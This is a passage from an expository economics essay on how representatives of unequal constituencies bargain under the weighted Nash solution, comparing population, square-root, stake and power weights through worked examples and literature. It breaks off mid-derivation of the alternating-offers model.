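The median member is the one in the middle when members are ranked by how strict a rule they want. Here that person belongs to the majority, so a median mandate also gives *x* = 0.67. More generally, a median mandate ignores how much is at stake for anyone else. A representative maximizing the median gain in the earlier example would choose X, and would still choose it if the third member gained 0.001 instead of 1.

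A ruling party may represent even fewer people. If only the government's 35 million supporters in A wanted a strict rule, a bargain among individuals would give *x* = 0.23. A government that bargained for its supporters with the weight of the whole country would still get 0.67. Several levels of delegation can have a similar effect. In a federation of three regions with three voters each, four of the nine voters can determine the federation's position if they are split evenly between two regions. Geometric means avoid this problem because weighting the regions' geometric means by population gives the geometric mean for the whole federation.

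Maximizing profit can be the right mandate for a company's shareholders. If each shareholder values money in proportion to the amount and cares only about dividends, each one's gain is a fixed fraction of the increase in profit, so small shareholders have the same interest as large ones. The geometric mean of their gains is also proportional to that increase, so maximizing profit maximizes it. But if the company's weight reflects its number of employees or customers, a profit mandate leaves out the people counted in that weight.

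In *Strategic union delegation and strike activity*, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch consider a union that can appoint delegates who maximize either its total surplus or the wage, as senior members might. Suppose the firm employs fewer people when the wage is higher. If the firm lays off workers at random, all members face the same risk, so maximizing the total surplus also maximizes the geometric mean. If the newest workers always lose their jobs first, a senior delegate can raise the wage at their expense. However, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch found that when the union and the firm have private information, surplus-maximizing delegates do not necessarily settle for a lower wage.

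A ratification rule can give minorities some protection without changing the representative's mandate. In Yoo and Sethi's model, two groups divide a fixed surplus and must each ratify the agreement. A higher ratification threshold increases a group's total share and reduces inequality within it. A group's size has no effect on its total share, but larger groups divide their share more unequally. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* illustrates the effect of the threshold with a treaty between the United States and Mexico. Because at least 64 of the 96 senators had to approve the treaty, Mexico was less able to play the states off against each other. A two-thirds rule still allows an agreement that gives the remaining third nothing.

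### When a member loses from every agreement

The geometric mean works only if everyone can gain. If three members' gains are 9, 9 and −1, the product is −81. If they are 9, −3 and −3, the product is 81, the same as for gains of 9, 9 and 1, because the two minus signs cancel.

The Nash solution avoids this absurdity by considering only agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point. Bergantiños and colleagues also define the bargaining problem so that at least one agreement is better for everyone, but real constituencies may not meet this condition. If one person in a country of 1.4 billion loses from every agreement, no agreement qualifies, so that person has a veto.

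If a member is indifferent between every agreement and having none, every product is zero and the formula cannot rank the agreements. The representative can leave that member out. Members who gain very little are harder to handle, because the product depends on percentage changes. Raising one member's gain from 0.01 to 0.02 makes up for cutting another's from 10 to 5.

One remedy is to compensate the members who lose. Suppose an agreement gives 99 members a gain of 10 dollars each and costs the hundredth member 1 dollar. If the 99 pay 2 cents each, the hundredth comes out 98 cents ahead. But if members can transfer money freely and value it in proportion to the amount, the Nash solution requires much larger payments. The total gain is 989 dollars, and the product of the members' gains is largest when each gains 9.89 dollars. The hundredth member would therefore receive 10.89 dollars. This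 follows from each member's right to refuse the agreement, but the other 99 could reasonably object that only 1 dollar of the payment compensates for a loss.

The representative could instead measure each member's utility from a guaranteed minimum below the disagreement point, such as a basic level of income and legal protection. A member whose utility falls from 5 at the disagreement point to 4 under the agreement has a gain of −1, but counts as 4 when measured from a minimum of 0. This ends the individual veto and still gives extra weight to people close to the minimum. However, the agreement depends on where the constituency sets the minimum, and it may no longer match the one that individuals with vetoes would reach.

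Economists have long disagreed about whether everyone should have a veto. Harstad recounts that Knut Wicksell argued for unanimity in 1896 because a majority could otherwise expropriate the minority. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock objected in 1962 that reaching unanimous decisions takes too much time and effort. Harstad himself objects that vetoes change whom people choose to represent them.

### Why a constituency may appoint someone tougher than itself

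Constituencies may gain by appointing representatives who do not share their preferences. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a delegate who is less eager for an agreement can get better terms.

A negotiator's contract can create this reluctance. *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* recommends promising the negotiator a rather small share of the result and a rather large bonus if the talks fail. Suppose two parties with equal weights divide a sum of 1. One hires a negotiator for 10 percent of whatever the party receives, or 0.04 if there is no agreement. When the party receives *x*, the negotiator's gain is

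0.1*x* − 0.04 = 0.1 × (*x* − 0.4).

The factor of 0.1 does not affect the solution, so the negotiator bargains as if the party had 0.4 to fall back on, and gets 0.7. After paying a fee of 0.07, the party keeps 0.63 instead of the 0.5 it could have got by bargaining for itself. The smaller the negotiator's share, the smaller the bonus needed to produce this effect. This works only if the other side knows about the contract and believes that the party will not change it.

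Elected delegates usually have no such contract, but voters can choose them for their preferences. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, modelled two nations that each divide one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting emissions. If nation *k* spends *x*ₖ on the public good, each of its citizens has the utility

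*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *θ* ln(1 − *x*ₖ),

where a higher *θ* means a stronger taste for the private good. A citizen who decided alone would spend 1 − *θ* on the public good. In each nation, a decisive citizen, called the principal, appoints an agent to bargain according to the symmetric Nash solution.

In Segendorff's example, both principals have a *θ* of 0.2. Each agent also decides what its nation will spend if the talks fail, an arrangement Segendorff calls strong delegation. In equilibrium, both principals appoint agents with a *θ* of 0.5. The table compares this outcome with three alternatives, including one in which only nation 1 appoints such an agent.

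| Who bargains | Spending on the public good, nations 1 and 2 | Principals' utilities, nations 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 and 0.80 | 1.28 and 1.28 |
| Both principals | 0.90 and 0.90 | 1.34 and 1.34 |
| Tough agent for nation 1, principal for nation 2 | 0.69 and 0.92 | 1.38 and 1.10 |
| Tough agents for both | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.22 and 1.22 |

If the talks failed, nation 1's tough agent would spend only 0.5 on the public good, whereas its principal would spend 0.8. This lowers nation 2's fallback utility from 1.28 to 0.98, so nation 2 accepts worse terms. Nation 2 can protect itself by appointing a tough agent too, which raises its principal's utility from 1.10 to 1.22. Both principals then end up worse off than if they had never negotiated, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

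Delegation harms the principals less if they keep control over what happens when talks fail. In the same example, they appoint agents with a *θ* of 0.28, and each principal gets a utility of 1.33. Segendorff proved that under this weak form of delegation both principals do better than without negotiations, but at least one does worse than if both had bargained in person. In another essay, Segendorff let the principals choose how much authority to give their agents, and in equilibrium they gave them full authority. Rota Graziosi (2009) likewise found that populations bind themselves to a "powerful conservative representative", and that this cancels the gains from political integration.

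Segendorff acknowledges that these results depend partly on the form of the utility function, but delegation can also hurt both sides in related models. In *Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (1989), Jones found that both parties appoint someone unlike themselves unless their tastes are identical, and that both often lose.

A delegate's attitude to risk can also matter. A party with square-root utility gets only a third of a sum against a risk-neutral party, but it would get half if it sent a risk-neutral delegate. Segendorff reports that Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian found a more general result in 1979, that parties who can misrepresent their preferences in Nash bargaining both claim to be risk-neutral. Joel Sobel extended the result to several goods and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Dallas Burtraw showed in 1992 that several equilibria are possible when parties can choose from a broader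 class of utility functions. In Segendorff's model, the tough agents are more risk-averse than their principals, which weakens them, but the threat they pose more than makes up for it.

### How voting rules change the choice of delegate

A tough delegate helps a district less when that delegate can be outvoted. In Harstad's model, districts elect delegates who decide on a public project and on payments between districts. A delegate who is lukewarm about the project gets better terms if included in the majority coalition, but a keen delegate is more likely to be included because the others can pay less for their support. Districts outside the coalition pay the maximum tax and receive no compensation.

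If a project needs only a small majority, what matters most to a district is belonging to that majority, so it elects a delegate who is keen on the project. If the required majority is large, the terms matter more, so the district elects a reluctant delegate. Without this strategic delegation, unanimity would be the best rule in this model, as Wicksell thought. With strategic delegation, unanimity leads districts to elect delegates who reject worthwhile projects, so the best rule requires a smaller majority.

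Harstad suggests that this could explain why observers consider the Council of the European Union, which usually needs unanimity or a large majority, more attached to the status quo than the European Parliament. The comparison is only suggestive, because Council members also represent national governments. But the weighted Nash solution, like unanimity, gives every party a veto, so the model gives reason to expect tough delegates under weighted Nash bargaining too.

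Internal voting rules can make a group a tougher bargainer even if it doesn't appoint an outsider. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) studies a group that makes repeated offers to an opponent whose cost of agreeing is unknown. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 1 or 3. An offer of 3 always succeeds, while an offer of 1 succeeds half the time. In a single round, a member who values agreement at 6 prefers to offer 3, for a certain gain of 3 instead of an average gain of 2.5. A member who values it at 4 prefers to offer 1, for an average gain of 1.5 instead of a certain gain of 1.

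When there are further rounds, a low offer also helps by revealing the opponent's cost, after which all members agree on what to offer. Members who might be outvoted later therefore favour lower offers than they would make alone. Anesi and Buisseret also found that members gradually give up influence to reduce the risk of failure, until one person controls all the offers. A group that starts with a democratic mandate can therefore end up with a representative who follows a single member's preferences.

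Even with population weights, constituencies have an incentive to appoint tough delegates, and small constituencies gain the most from doing so. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a fallback of 0.4 raised the smaller party's share of a sum of 1 from 0.2 to 0.52, and a delegate who bargains as if the party had that fallback achieves the same. The same tactic raises the larger party's share only from 0.8 to 0.88. If both parties appoint such delegates, they get 0.56 and 0.44, much closer to an equal division than the weights imply. An arbitrator who wants population weights to have their full effect must therefore estimate the members' gains directly instead of inferring them from how their delegates bargain.

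## Weights by population: equal, proportional or in between

An arbitrator who wants population weights to have their full effect needs a reason to weight by population. The choice of weights matters a great deal to the three governments that represent 1,400, 350 and 50 million people. The table shows their weights under four rules and the amount each inhabitant gets when the governments divide a fund of one dollar per person and value money in proportion to the amount. The mixed rule divides half of the total weight equally among the governments and the other half in proportion to population.

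| Rule | Weight of 1,400 million | Weight of 350 million | Weight of 50 million | Dollars per inhabitant, largest to smallest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 77.8% | 19.4% | 2.8% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Square root | 59.2% | 29.6% | 11.2% | 0.76, 1.52, 4.03 |
| Mixed | 55.6% | 26.4% | 18.1% | 0.71, 1.36, 6.50 |
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.43, 1.71, 12.00 |

Moving from equal to proportional weights slightly more than doubles the largest government's weight and divides the smallest government's weight by 12. Unlike the mixed rule, equal, square-root and proportional weights belong to the family that Chae and Moulin characterized, with size exponents of 0, 0.5 and 1.

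### People or governments

The argument for proportional weights starts from the claim that agreements matter because of their effects on people, and that a government has no welfare apart from that of its people. If each person also counts equally, the symmetry axiom applies to the 1,800 million inhabitants instead of the three governments. The benchmark is then the agreement that all the inhabitants would reach if each could veto it. Representatives weighted by population reach the same agreement if each maximizes the geometric mean of its members' gains.

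When diplomats appeal to sovereign equality, the first principle in the Charter of the United Nations, they reject the idea that only people count. A state of any size signs agreements, enacts them and answers for breaches. Its people also have an interest in governing themselves that they can only pursue together.

The weighted Nash solution already respects sovereign equality in one way, because every government can refuse, but whether every government should also have equal influence over the terms is a separate question. Equal weights are hard to defend for the fund, since each inhabitant of the smallest country would get 28 times as much as each inhabitant of the largest. They are more plausible for a common rule. If the smallest country wants a strict rule, the other two want a lax one, and the frontier is straight, proportional weights give the smallest country's 50 million people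 2.8 percent of their best possible gain. They would then live under a rule set almost entirely by the other two countries.

A defender of proportional weights can answer that 50 million people scattered across the two larger countries might want the strict rule just as much, and nobody would give them extra weight. A defender of equal weights has to reply that a people with its own parliament and courts loses something that scattered individuals never had. That may well be true, but it is a reason to subtract the loss of self-government from the country's gains under the agreement, which improves its terms in the same way as a better disagreement point. The reply supports equal weights only if a state's standing matters over and above everything the state does for its people.

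### Small peoples and repeated losses

Even someone who accepts that only people count may hesitate to count each of them equally, because a small population with a weight of 2.8 percent will lose nearly every time in a series of bargains over common rules.

How bad this is depends on whether the governments negotiate matters separately or together. Suppose they must settle 36 matters. The smallest country cares only about the status of its language, while everyone else cares equally about all 36 matters and wants the opposite outcome on language. If the governments bargain over language alone, the smallest country, with its weight of 1/36, gets 1/36 of what it wants. If they settle all 36 matters in one agreement, the smallest country gets everything it wants on language, because giving way completely there reduces everyone else's gain by only 1/36 of its maximum. Equal counting is thus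 much less harsh on small peoples when they can concede matters they care little about, but it stays harsh if they care about every matter as much as everyone else does.

*Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* gives another reason for overweighting some groups. When groups vote together voluntarily, those with the least incentive to take part may need more weight than they would get on efficiency grounds alone. If groups differ only in population, this justifies a minimum representation for small ones. The argument is weaker for Nash bargaining than for voting. Joining a vote can leave a group worse off, but Nash bargaining never leaves a party below its disagreement point, so even a party with a tiny weight has a reason to sign. But if a party can break the agreement later, a tiny gain gives it little reason to comply.

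### Borders

Another argument for proportional weights is that moving a border should not change the agreement if nobody's interests change. Equal and square-root weights fail this test, because a group increases its total weight by splitting.

Weights proportional to land area or national income would also pass the test, since a country's area and income add up as its population does when it splits. Choosing population requires the further claim that people count, and count equally. The test rules out weights between equal and proportional, but it gives no reason to weight by population rather than income.

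The test does not apply where a new border changes what people want. This answers the objection that borders are not arbitrary, since they often separate peoples with different languages and histories. A new state may also gain better options outside the agreement. An arbitrator can account for these through the disagreement point, without changing the weights.

### Where square roots come from

Much of the research on unequal constituencies concerns two-tier voting, in which people vote within their constituencies and each constituency's delegate then casts a block of votes in a council that decides by majority. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, compare two such bodies. California had 11.9 percent of the US population and about 10.2 percent of the Electoral College votes, while Wyoming had 0.2 percent of the population and 0.6 percent of the votes.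 Under the rules the Council of the European Union used until 2017, Germany had 16.3 percent of the population but 8.4 percent of the votes, and Malta had 0.1 percent of the population and 0.8 percent of the votes. Votes in the Council grew roughly with the square root of population.

The statistician Lionel Penrose gave a reason for using square roots of population in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. Suppose everyone votes yes or no by tossing a coin. One person's vote decides the result in their constituency only if the other votes split evenly. The chance of this is 8 percent with 100 other voters and 4 percent with 400. Quadrupling the electorate halves each voter's chance instead of quartering it. To give all voters the same influence on the council's decisions, the delegate of a constituency four times as large therefore needs only twice the power. Politicians have used the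 argument when it served their interests, and Kurz and colleagues mention Poland's leaders in the negotiations over the Lisbon Treaty.

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, asked instead which weights maximize the total expected utility of all citizens. They found that a delegate's weight should equal the expected surplus of citizens who agree with the delegate's vote over those who disagree. If 62 percent of a country favours a proposal and 38 percent opposes it, the surplus is 24 percent of the population.

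In their example, two countries have one inhabitant each and a third has three, and all five people are equally likely to prefer either of two options. The three people in the large country all agree a quarter of the time, for a surplus of 3. Otherwise they split two to one, for a surplus of 1. The average surplus is 1.5, so the efficient weights are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the third, as if each had one vote. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 would let the large country decide alone, even when only two of its inhabitants favor an option and the other three people oppose it.

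### Independent and shared opinions

Both arguments favour square roots because independent opinions nearly cancel out. If the inhabitants of the three countries chose sides by tossing coins, the expected surpluses would be about 30,000, 15,000 and 5,600 people, which are proportional to the square roots of the populations. A slim majority would decide a large country's vote, and most of its population would add nothing to the case for either side.

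If compatriots influence each other or share circumstances, the surplus grows with the population. If each country typically splits 62 to 38, in either direction, the surpluses are 336 million, 84 million and 12 million, and the efficient weights are proportional to population.

Coin tossing is a poor model of how real electorates vote. Even the fairly close Irish vote on the Lisbon Treaty, with 53.4 percent against and 46.6 percent in favour, had a margin of 6.8 percentage points. A million people tossing coins would typically produce a margin of about 0.08 points.

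Barberà and Jackson described the cases in between by dividing each country into independent blocks of people who always agree. If all blocks are the same size, large countries have more of them, and the weights approach square roots of population as the number of blocks grows. With blocks of a million people, Germany's 83 blocks give it a weight of 7.3 and Italy's 58 give it 6.1. If every country has the same number of blocks, the weights are proportional to population. The weights in the Nice Treaty of 2000 fit the model with million-person blocks much better than they fit population, while those that the European Union's Constitutional Convention proposed in 2003 were exactly proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson doubted that either model matched Europe. Luxembourg surely has more than one block, but surely fewer than Germany, which suggests weights between those of the two models.

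Voting records could help settle such questions. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) shows how to estimate how strongly voters influence one another, using a model that physicists apply to the alignment of neighbouring atoms in magnets. In this model, a group's typical voting margin grows with the square root of its size when the influence is weak, and in proportion to its size once the influence exceeds a critical strength.

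The same contrast appears when a council chooses from a range of options, such as possible tax rates. In the model of Kurz and colleagues, each delegate wants what the median citizen at home wants, and the council adopts the position of its weighted median delegate. A citizen's chance of being the median at home is 1 divided by the population, so everyone has the same influence only if a country four times as large prevails in the council four times as often. If opinions are independent, the median of a large population varies less, which puts the larger country's delegate in the middle of the council twice as often even with equal votes. Doubling that delegate's votes then makes the country prevail four times as often. But if a shared national mood shifts everyone's opinion in a country, the delegates' positions vary about equally, and the larger country loses the advantage it had with equal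 votes.

In a large country, even a slight national mood shared by all citizens can move the median opinion much more than individual differences do. Suppose individual opinions are normally distributed and the mood varies only 1 percent as much as they do. In a country of 50 million, the mood still moves the median about 56 times as much as individual differences do. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, conclude that a delegate's power should then be proportional to population. They measure power by the Shapley–Shubik index, which is a delegate's chance of turning a losing coalition into a winning one when delegates join in random order.

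The same paper also points out a weakness in the case for square roots, which assumes that opinions have nothing to do with borders. If that were true, nobody could object to redrawing the constituencies to have equal populations, and no one would need to choose weights. *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter* makes the same observation and notes that a single constituency would do even better. The objection applies at least where borders can be moved.

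Even when everyone within each country agrees, proportional weights can satisfy more people than equal weights while treating them less equally. Suppose each of the three countries is equally likely to want either option, and a majority of votes decides. With votes proportional to population, the largest country always wins and the others get their way half the time, so on average 1,600 million people are satisfied. With one vote per country, everyone has a 75 percent chance of getting their way, but on average only 1,350 million people are satisfied. Barberà and Jackson likewise found that efficient weights can leave citizens of large and small countries with very different prospects.

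### What changes when everyone must agree

The case for square-root weights depends on council delegates being able to vote only yes or no. A large block of votes therefore hides the people at home who disagreed, and weighting the block by its expected surplus accounts for them. Bargaining does not have this problem when a representative maximizes a geometric mean of members' gains, because each member's gain affects how the representative ranks the agreements.

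Opposing interests also no longer cancel out in a bargain among individuals. Suppose half of the 1,400 million people in the largest country want a strict rule, while the other half and everyone in the two smaller countries want a lax one. If an arbitrator adds up utilities, the two halves offset each other and the remaining 400 million people decide the outcome. In the bargain among individuals, the 700 million who want a strict rule get 700/1,800, or 39 percent, of their best possible gain if the frontier is straight. Population weights give the same result if the representatives use geometric means. Square-root weights with the same mandates reduce the share to 30 percent, only because those 700 million people live in a large country. If the largest country's representative serves only a majority, the interests of everyone else in that country are again hidden, but the remedy is to change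 the mandate rather than the weight.

Another argument for intermediate weights is no stronger. According to Kurz and colleagues, Koriyama and others assumed that each further decision in a person's favour matters less to that person than the one before, and found that votes should then rise less than in proportion to population. The Nash product already has a similar effect because it depends on percentage changes, so a given increase counts for less when it goes to someone who already gains a lot. Giving large populations less than proportional weight as well would correct for this twice.

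Votes and weights also differ in how finely an institution can adjust them. With square-root votes, the largest of the three governments would have 59 percent and would win every majority vote. Even with more parties, votes can be a poor guide to power. Kurz and colleagues describe four constituencies with 42, 25, 24 and 9 percent of the population. If their votes match these figures, the smallest has as much power as each of the two in the middle, because any of the three can complete a majority with the largest. Votes of 40, 25, 25 and 10 percent produce a much better match, with power of about 42, 25, 25 and 8 percent. The weighted Nash solution needs no such correction, since a small change in weight produces a small change in the agreement as long as the feasible set is convex.

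The remaining argument for intermediate weights is that they are a compromise. Someone who thinks that both people and states count can divide the total weight between them, as the mixed rule does. This is easier to defend than a square root because its advocates must state how much statehood should count. But the mixed rule rewards countries more for splitting. If the smallest country became two equal countries, their combined weight would rise from 18.1 to 26.4 percent under the mixed rule, compared with a rise from 11.2 to 15.1 percent under square roots. A mixed rule therefore needs strict limits on what counts as a state.

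### Committees that bargain under a voting rule

Laruelle and Valenciano's work on committees that seek a general agreement under a voting rule connects the two literatures most closely. *Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees* (2005) summarizes their axiomatic result. They kept Nash's conditions, extended symmetry to cover the members' roles in the voting rule as well as their utilities, and added that a member whose vote never makes a difference gains nothing. The outcome must then be a weighted Nash solution whose weights depend only on the voting rule. Adding a condition on how a change in the winning coalitions affects the division of a sum makes the weights equal to the Shapley–Shubik index.

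Their paper also describes a procedure that leads to weighted solutions. A member needs the backing of a winning coalition to make a proposal, but the proposal takes effect only if everyone accepts it. If a refusal is very unlikely to end the talks, each member's weight is roughly that member's chance of proposing, as in the models with random proposers that Anbarci and Sun summarize. The voting rule can therefore affect a unanimous agreement by affecting who gets to propose.

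Kurz and colleagues report that Laruelle and Valenciano sought a "neutral" voting rule for representatives of groups of different sizes, and that such a rule must give each representative bargaining power in proportion to the size of the constituency. This agrees with the argument from individual bargaining, and it does not depend on whether people vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no.

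The three governments show how hard this can be to put into practice. With only three members, every value of the index is a multiple of one sixth. The rule that comes closest to proportional weights requires the consent of the largest government and at least one other. The governments could achieve this by giving each member votes in proportion to its population and setting the threshold at 80 percent. The weights are then 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the fund pays 86 cents to each inhabitant of the two larger countries and 6 dollars to each inhabitant of the smallest.

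If every government has a veto, the index is one third for each, and the outcome is the symmetric Nash solution. The model thus supports proportional weights as a standard of fairness, but it predicts that governments with equal vetoes will not reach them unless another part of the procedure favours those with larger populations.

### What people regard as the best compromise

Experiments could show whether the Nash product matches people's sense of fairness. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared it with the utilitarian sum, which adds utilities. They asked US adults to imagine a local health department considering three proposals, each with different benefits for three groups of residents, and to choose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives.

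In one scenario with three groups, the first proposal cuts the cost of a visit by 51 dollars for one group and 1 dollar for each of the other two. The second cuts it by 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and the third by 51 dollars for every group. The second proposal has the highest sum of savings, 203 dollars, and the third has the highest product.

Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, who each judged four scenarios. In three conditions they saw charts that represented the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both, and in the fourth they saw only numbers. Each condition produced 216 answers to scenarios in which the two rules disagreed.

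| Condition | Answers matching the Nash product | Answers matching the utilitarian sum |
|---|---|---|
| With charts | 145 to 165 of 216 | 24 to 38 of 216 |
| Without charts | 116 of 216 | 37 of 216 |

Random guessing would have produced about 72 answers for each rule, so participants clearly preferred the Nash product and chose the utilitarian option less often than chance. The result without charts is less reliable, because even when both rules agreed on the best option, those participants chose it in only 56 of 132 cases, compared with 85 to 100 in the conditions with charts.

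The preference may also reflect a more general dislike of inequality. Moore and colleagues compared the Nash product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for unequal benefits. Participants preferred the Nash product wherever the two rules disagreed. But at two moderate levels of the penalty the rules never disagreed, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them at those levels.

The study by Moore and colleagues also provides almost no evidence about population weights. Their formula raises each group's utility to the power of its size, but all three groups were the same size in the scenarios that participants saw (33 people each in the example above). Equal, square-root and proportional weights would therefore all have led to the same predictions. The researchers explain in the supplement that they used equal groups because these are easier for participants to grasp and keep the formula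 simple.

Population weights appear only in a separate analysis of existing data. Moore and colleagues took preferences from the Moral Machine project, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save, and weighted countries by population. The Nash product and the utilitarian sum disagreed in 89 of 12,600 comparisons. The analysis measures how often the choice of rule matters, but nobody judged whether the weights were fair.

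Two questions about groups of unequal size would be enough to tell the three rules apart. In the earlier example, the three options give the members of two groups gains of (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9). With 80 people in one group and 20 in the other, proportional weights select (0.9, 0.1), while equal and square-root weights select (0.6, 0.5). With 160 people against 10, proportional and square-root weights both select (0.9, 0.1), and only equal weights select (0.6, 0.5).

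### People who belong to several constituencies

Weighting by population assumes that each person belongs to exactly one constituency. This is roughly true of countries, but not when companies and other institutions also send representatives. The same person may then be represented by their country, a company they buy from and an institution where they work or study.

Suppose a country of 100 million people bargains over a common rule with a company that represents its 60 million customers. Of the customers, 40 million are also citizens, so there are 120 million people in all. Those 40 million want a strict rule, and the other 80 million want a lax one. If the frontier is straight, a bargain among individuals would give those who want the strict rule a third of their best possible gain. If the country and the company bargain instead, with weights of 100 and 60 million, and each uses the geometric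 mean of its members' gains, each of the 40 million counts twice and they get half of their best possible gain.

One remedy is to divide each person's weight among the constituencies they belong to. Half of each shared member's weight goes to the country and half to the company, which gives the parties weights of 80 and 40 million. But if the representatives still treat all their members alike, the gain of the 40 million falls only from 50 to 49 percent, because they still make up two fifths of the country's members and two thirds of the company's. The agreement matches the bargain among individuals only if each representative also gives its shared members half the exponent of the others when it calculates its geometric mean.

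Assigning everyone to a single constituency is simpler. EU citizens who live in another member state, for example, may vote in either country in European elections, but not in both. A similar rule for customers and employees would require a register of who belongs where, and companies would have a reason to inflate their figures.

Both remedies treat a person as having one overall gain, whichever representative speaks for them. But a company may represent only its customers' interest in a cheap service and leave their interest in safety to the government. Dividing a customer's weight equally between the two representatives then implies that the two interests matter equally, which population figures cannot establish. It would be better for each representative to consider everything its members gain or lose, although a company has little incentive to do so.

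Even within one country, an arbitrator must decide whom to count. Kurz and colleagues note that in *Evenwel v. Abbott* the US Supreme Court discussed registered voters and eligible voters as alternatives to total population. Counting only voters would leave out children and most resident foreigners, although an agreement can affect them as much as voters. If people count because an agreement affects them, total population is the better measure, and the representative's mandate should include the gains of those who cannot vote.

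## Weights by stake and weights by power

Weighting parties by population ignores how much an agreement affects each person. A fishing village's survival may depend on a limit on river pollution that only slightly raises an upstream city's waste treatment costs, yet population weights favour the city. An arbitrator could instead weight each party by its stake, meaning how much it stands to gain or lose. Weights can also represent bargaining power, which may differ from both population and stake.

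### Why the formula ignores the size of a stake

Suppose two countries share a river and must agree on one discharge limit. The downstream country wants a strict limit, worth 100 million dollars a year to it, and the upstream country wants a lax one, worth 10 million a year to it. Each country's gain falls linearly to zero at the other's ideal limit, both value money in proportion to the amount, and neither gains anything without an agreement. The symmetric Nash solution is the limit halfway between the two ideals, which gives the downstream country 50 million dollars a year and the upstream country 5 million.

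The downstream country has ten times as much at stake, but this does not move the limit closer to its ideal, because a scale-invariant solution is unaffected by one party caring more than another about the agreement as a whole. The solution does depend on which issues each party cares about most, so a small country could get its way on the status of its language.

A large stake can even be a disadvantage if it is what a party would lose without an agreement. Suppose two parties divide a sum of 1, and party 1 would lose 0.4 if the talks failed. The disagreement point is (−0.4, 0), and the product (*x* + 0.4)(1 − *x*), where *x* is party 1's share, is largest at *x* = 0.3. If party 1 had nothing to lose, it would receive 0.5.

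If the two countries on the river could pay each other, the difference in their stakes would affect the symmetric solution. They would choose the strict limit, because it produces a total gain of 100 million dollars while the halfway limit produces only 55 million, and the downstream country would pay the upstream one 50 million. But a poor fishing village may be unable to afford such a payment, even when its survival is at stake.

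When payments are impossible, an arbitrator who wants stakes to count must measure them separately and put them into the weights. With stakes of 100 million and 10 million dollars, the weights are 10/11 and 1/11, and the countries gain about 90.9 million and 0.9 million dollars. Each falls about 9.1 million dollars short of what its own ideal limit would give it. On a straight frontier, stake weights always equalize the parties' sacrifices, which is a reasonable argument for using them. Maximizing the total gain would instead impose the strict limit, and the upstream country would bear the whole sacrifice.

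The argument does not apply to dividing a good. Suppose the countries divide the river's water, and downstream farmers earn ten times as much from each litre as upstream farmers do. With equal shares, the downstream farmers would already earn ten times as much. Stake weights would give them ten elevenths of the water and a hundred times the upstream farmers' earnings.

An arbitrator must also settle the stakes before anyone narrows the options. Suppose two parties could each gain up to 1 from a common rule, so they have equal weights and each gains 0.5. The chair then excludes every option that gives party 1 more than 0.5. The original agreement is still available, but if the arbitrator recalculates the stakes from the remaining options, party 1 has only half as much at stake as party 2. Its weight falls to a third, so its gain falls too. Recalculating the stakes this way violates independence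 of irrelevant alternatives and gives each party a reason to keep its opponent's favourite options off the agenda.

### What each measure of stake compares

Exposure to harm is the most obvious measure of stake, but analysts often express it in money. *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements under different sets of bargaining* (Yu, van Ierland and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that divides the world into twelve regions and estimates how much climate damage each would avoid if emissions fell. Three rich regions, the United States, Japan and Europe, receive 65 percent of the benefits in this model and have 69 percent of the GDP. India receives 5 percent of the benefits. Using these figures as stakes would come close to weighting regions by income.

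Weighting by money at risk has the same weakness. Suppose a company with assets of 1 billion dollars could lose 10 million, and a household with 20,000 dollars could lose 10,000. In dollars, the company's stake is 1,000 times as large. But if the arbitrator assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, equal percentage losses matter equally. The company's loss of 1 percent then lowers its owner's utility by 0.01, while the household's loss of half its wealth lowers its utility by 0.69, so the household has 69 times as much at stake. Both calculations use the same accounts, so the accounts don't determine how a dollar lost by the rich compares with a dollar lost by the poor.

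Counting lives avoids that comparison if each death counts equally, but it requires other comparisons. If 1,000 people each face a 1 in 100 risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 10. It is also 10 if 10 million people each face a 1 in a million risk. Weighting by expected deaths gives these two constituencies equal weight, although many people would give priority to those in serious danger. A third constituency that stood to lose its farmland but no lives would have a weight of zero, and the others could then choose an agreement that harmed it without benefiting themselves. To give it a positive weight, the arbitrator has to decide how many livelihoods matter as much as one life.

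A constituency's total stake is the number of its members multiplied by their average stake. If everyone has the same amount at stake, stake weights equal population weights. Unequal stakes can help small constituencies, but not always by much. For 10,000 islanders to have the same weight as the other 8 billion people in the world, each would need 800,000 times as much at stake as the average person elsewhere.

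Stakes are also harder to verify than populations. A census can count a country's inhabitants, but only they know how much they care about a rule, and their government has a reason to exaggerate. Asking people to pay for what they want would discourage exaggeration but would again favour those with money.

### Patience and the risk of breakdown

Power weights describe what happens when the parties negotiate, so they do not require anyone to compare the parties' utilities. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected the Nash formula to a model in which two parties take turns making offers. Either party may refuse an offer and make the next one, but each values a later gain less than an immediate one.

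Let *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ be the parties' discount rates, and let *τ* be the time between offers. Call the gains (*u*₁, *u*₂) when party 1 makes the offer and (*v*₁, *v*₂) when party 2 does. A party that makes an offer gives the other side exactly what it could get by refusing and waiting, so

*v*₁ = *e*^(−*ρ*₁*τ*) × *u*₁ and *u*₂ = *e*^(−*ρ*₂*τ*) × *v*₂.

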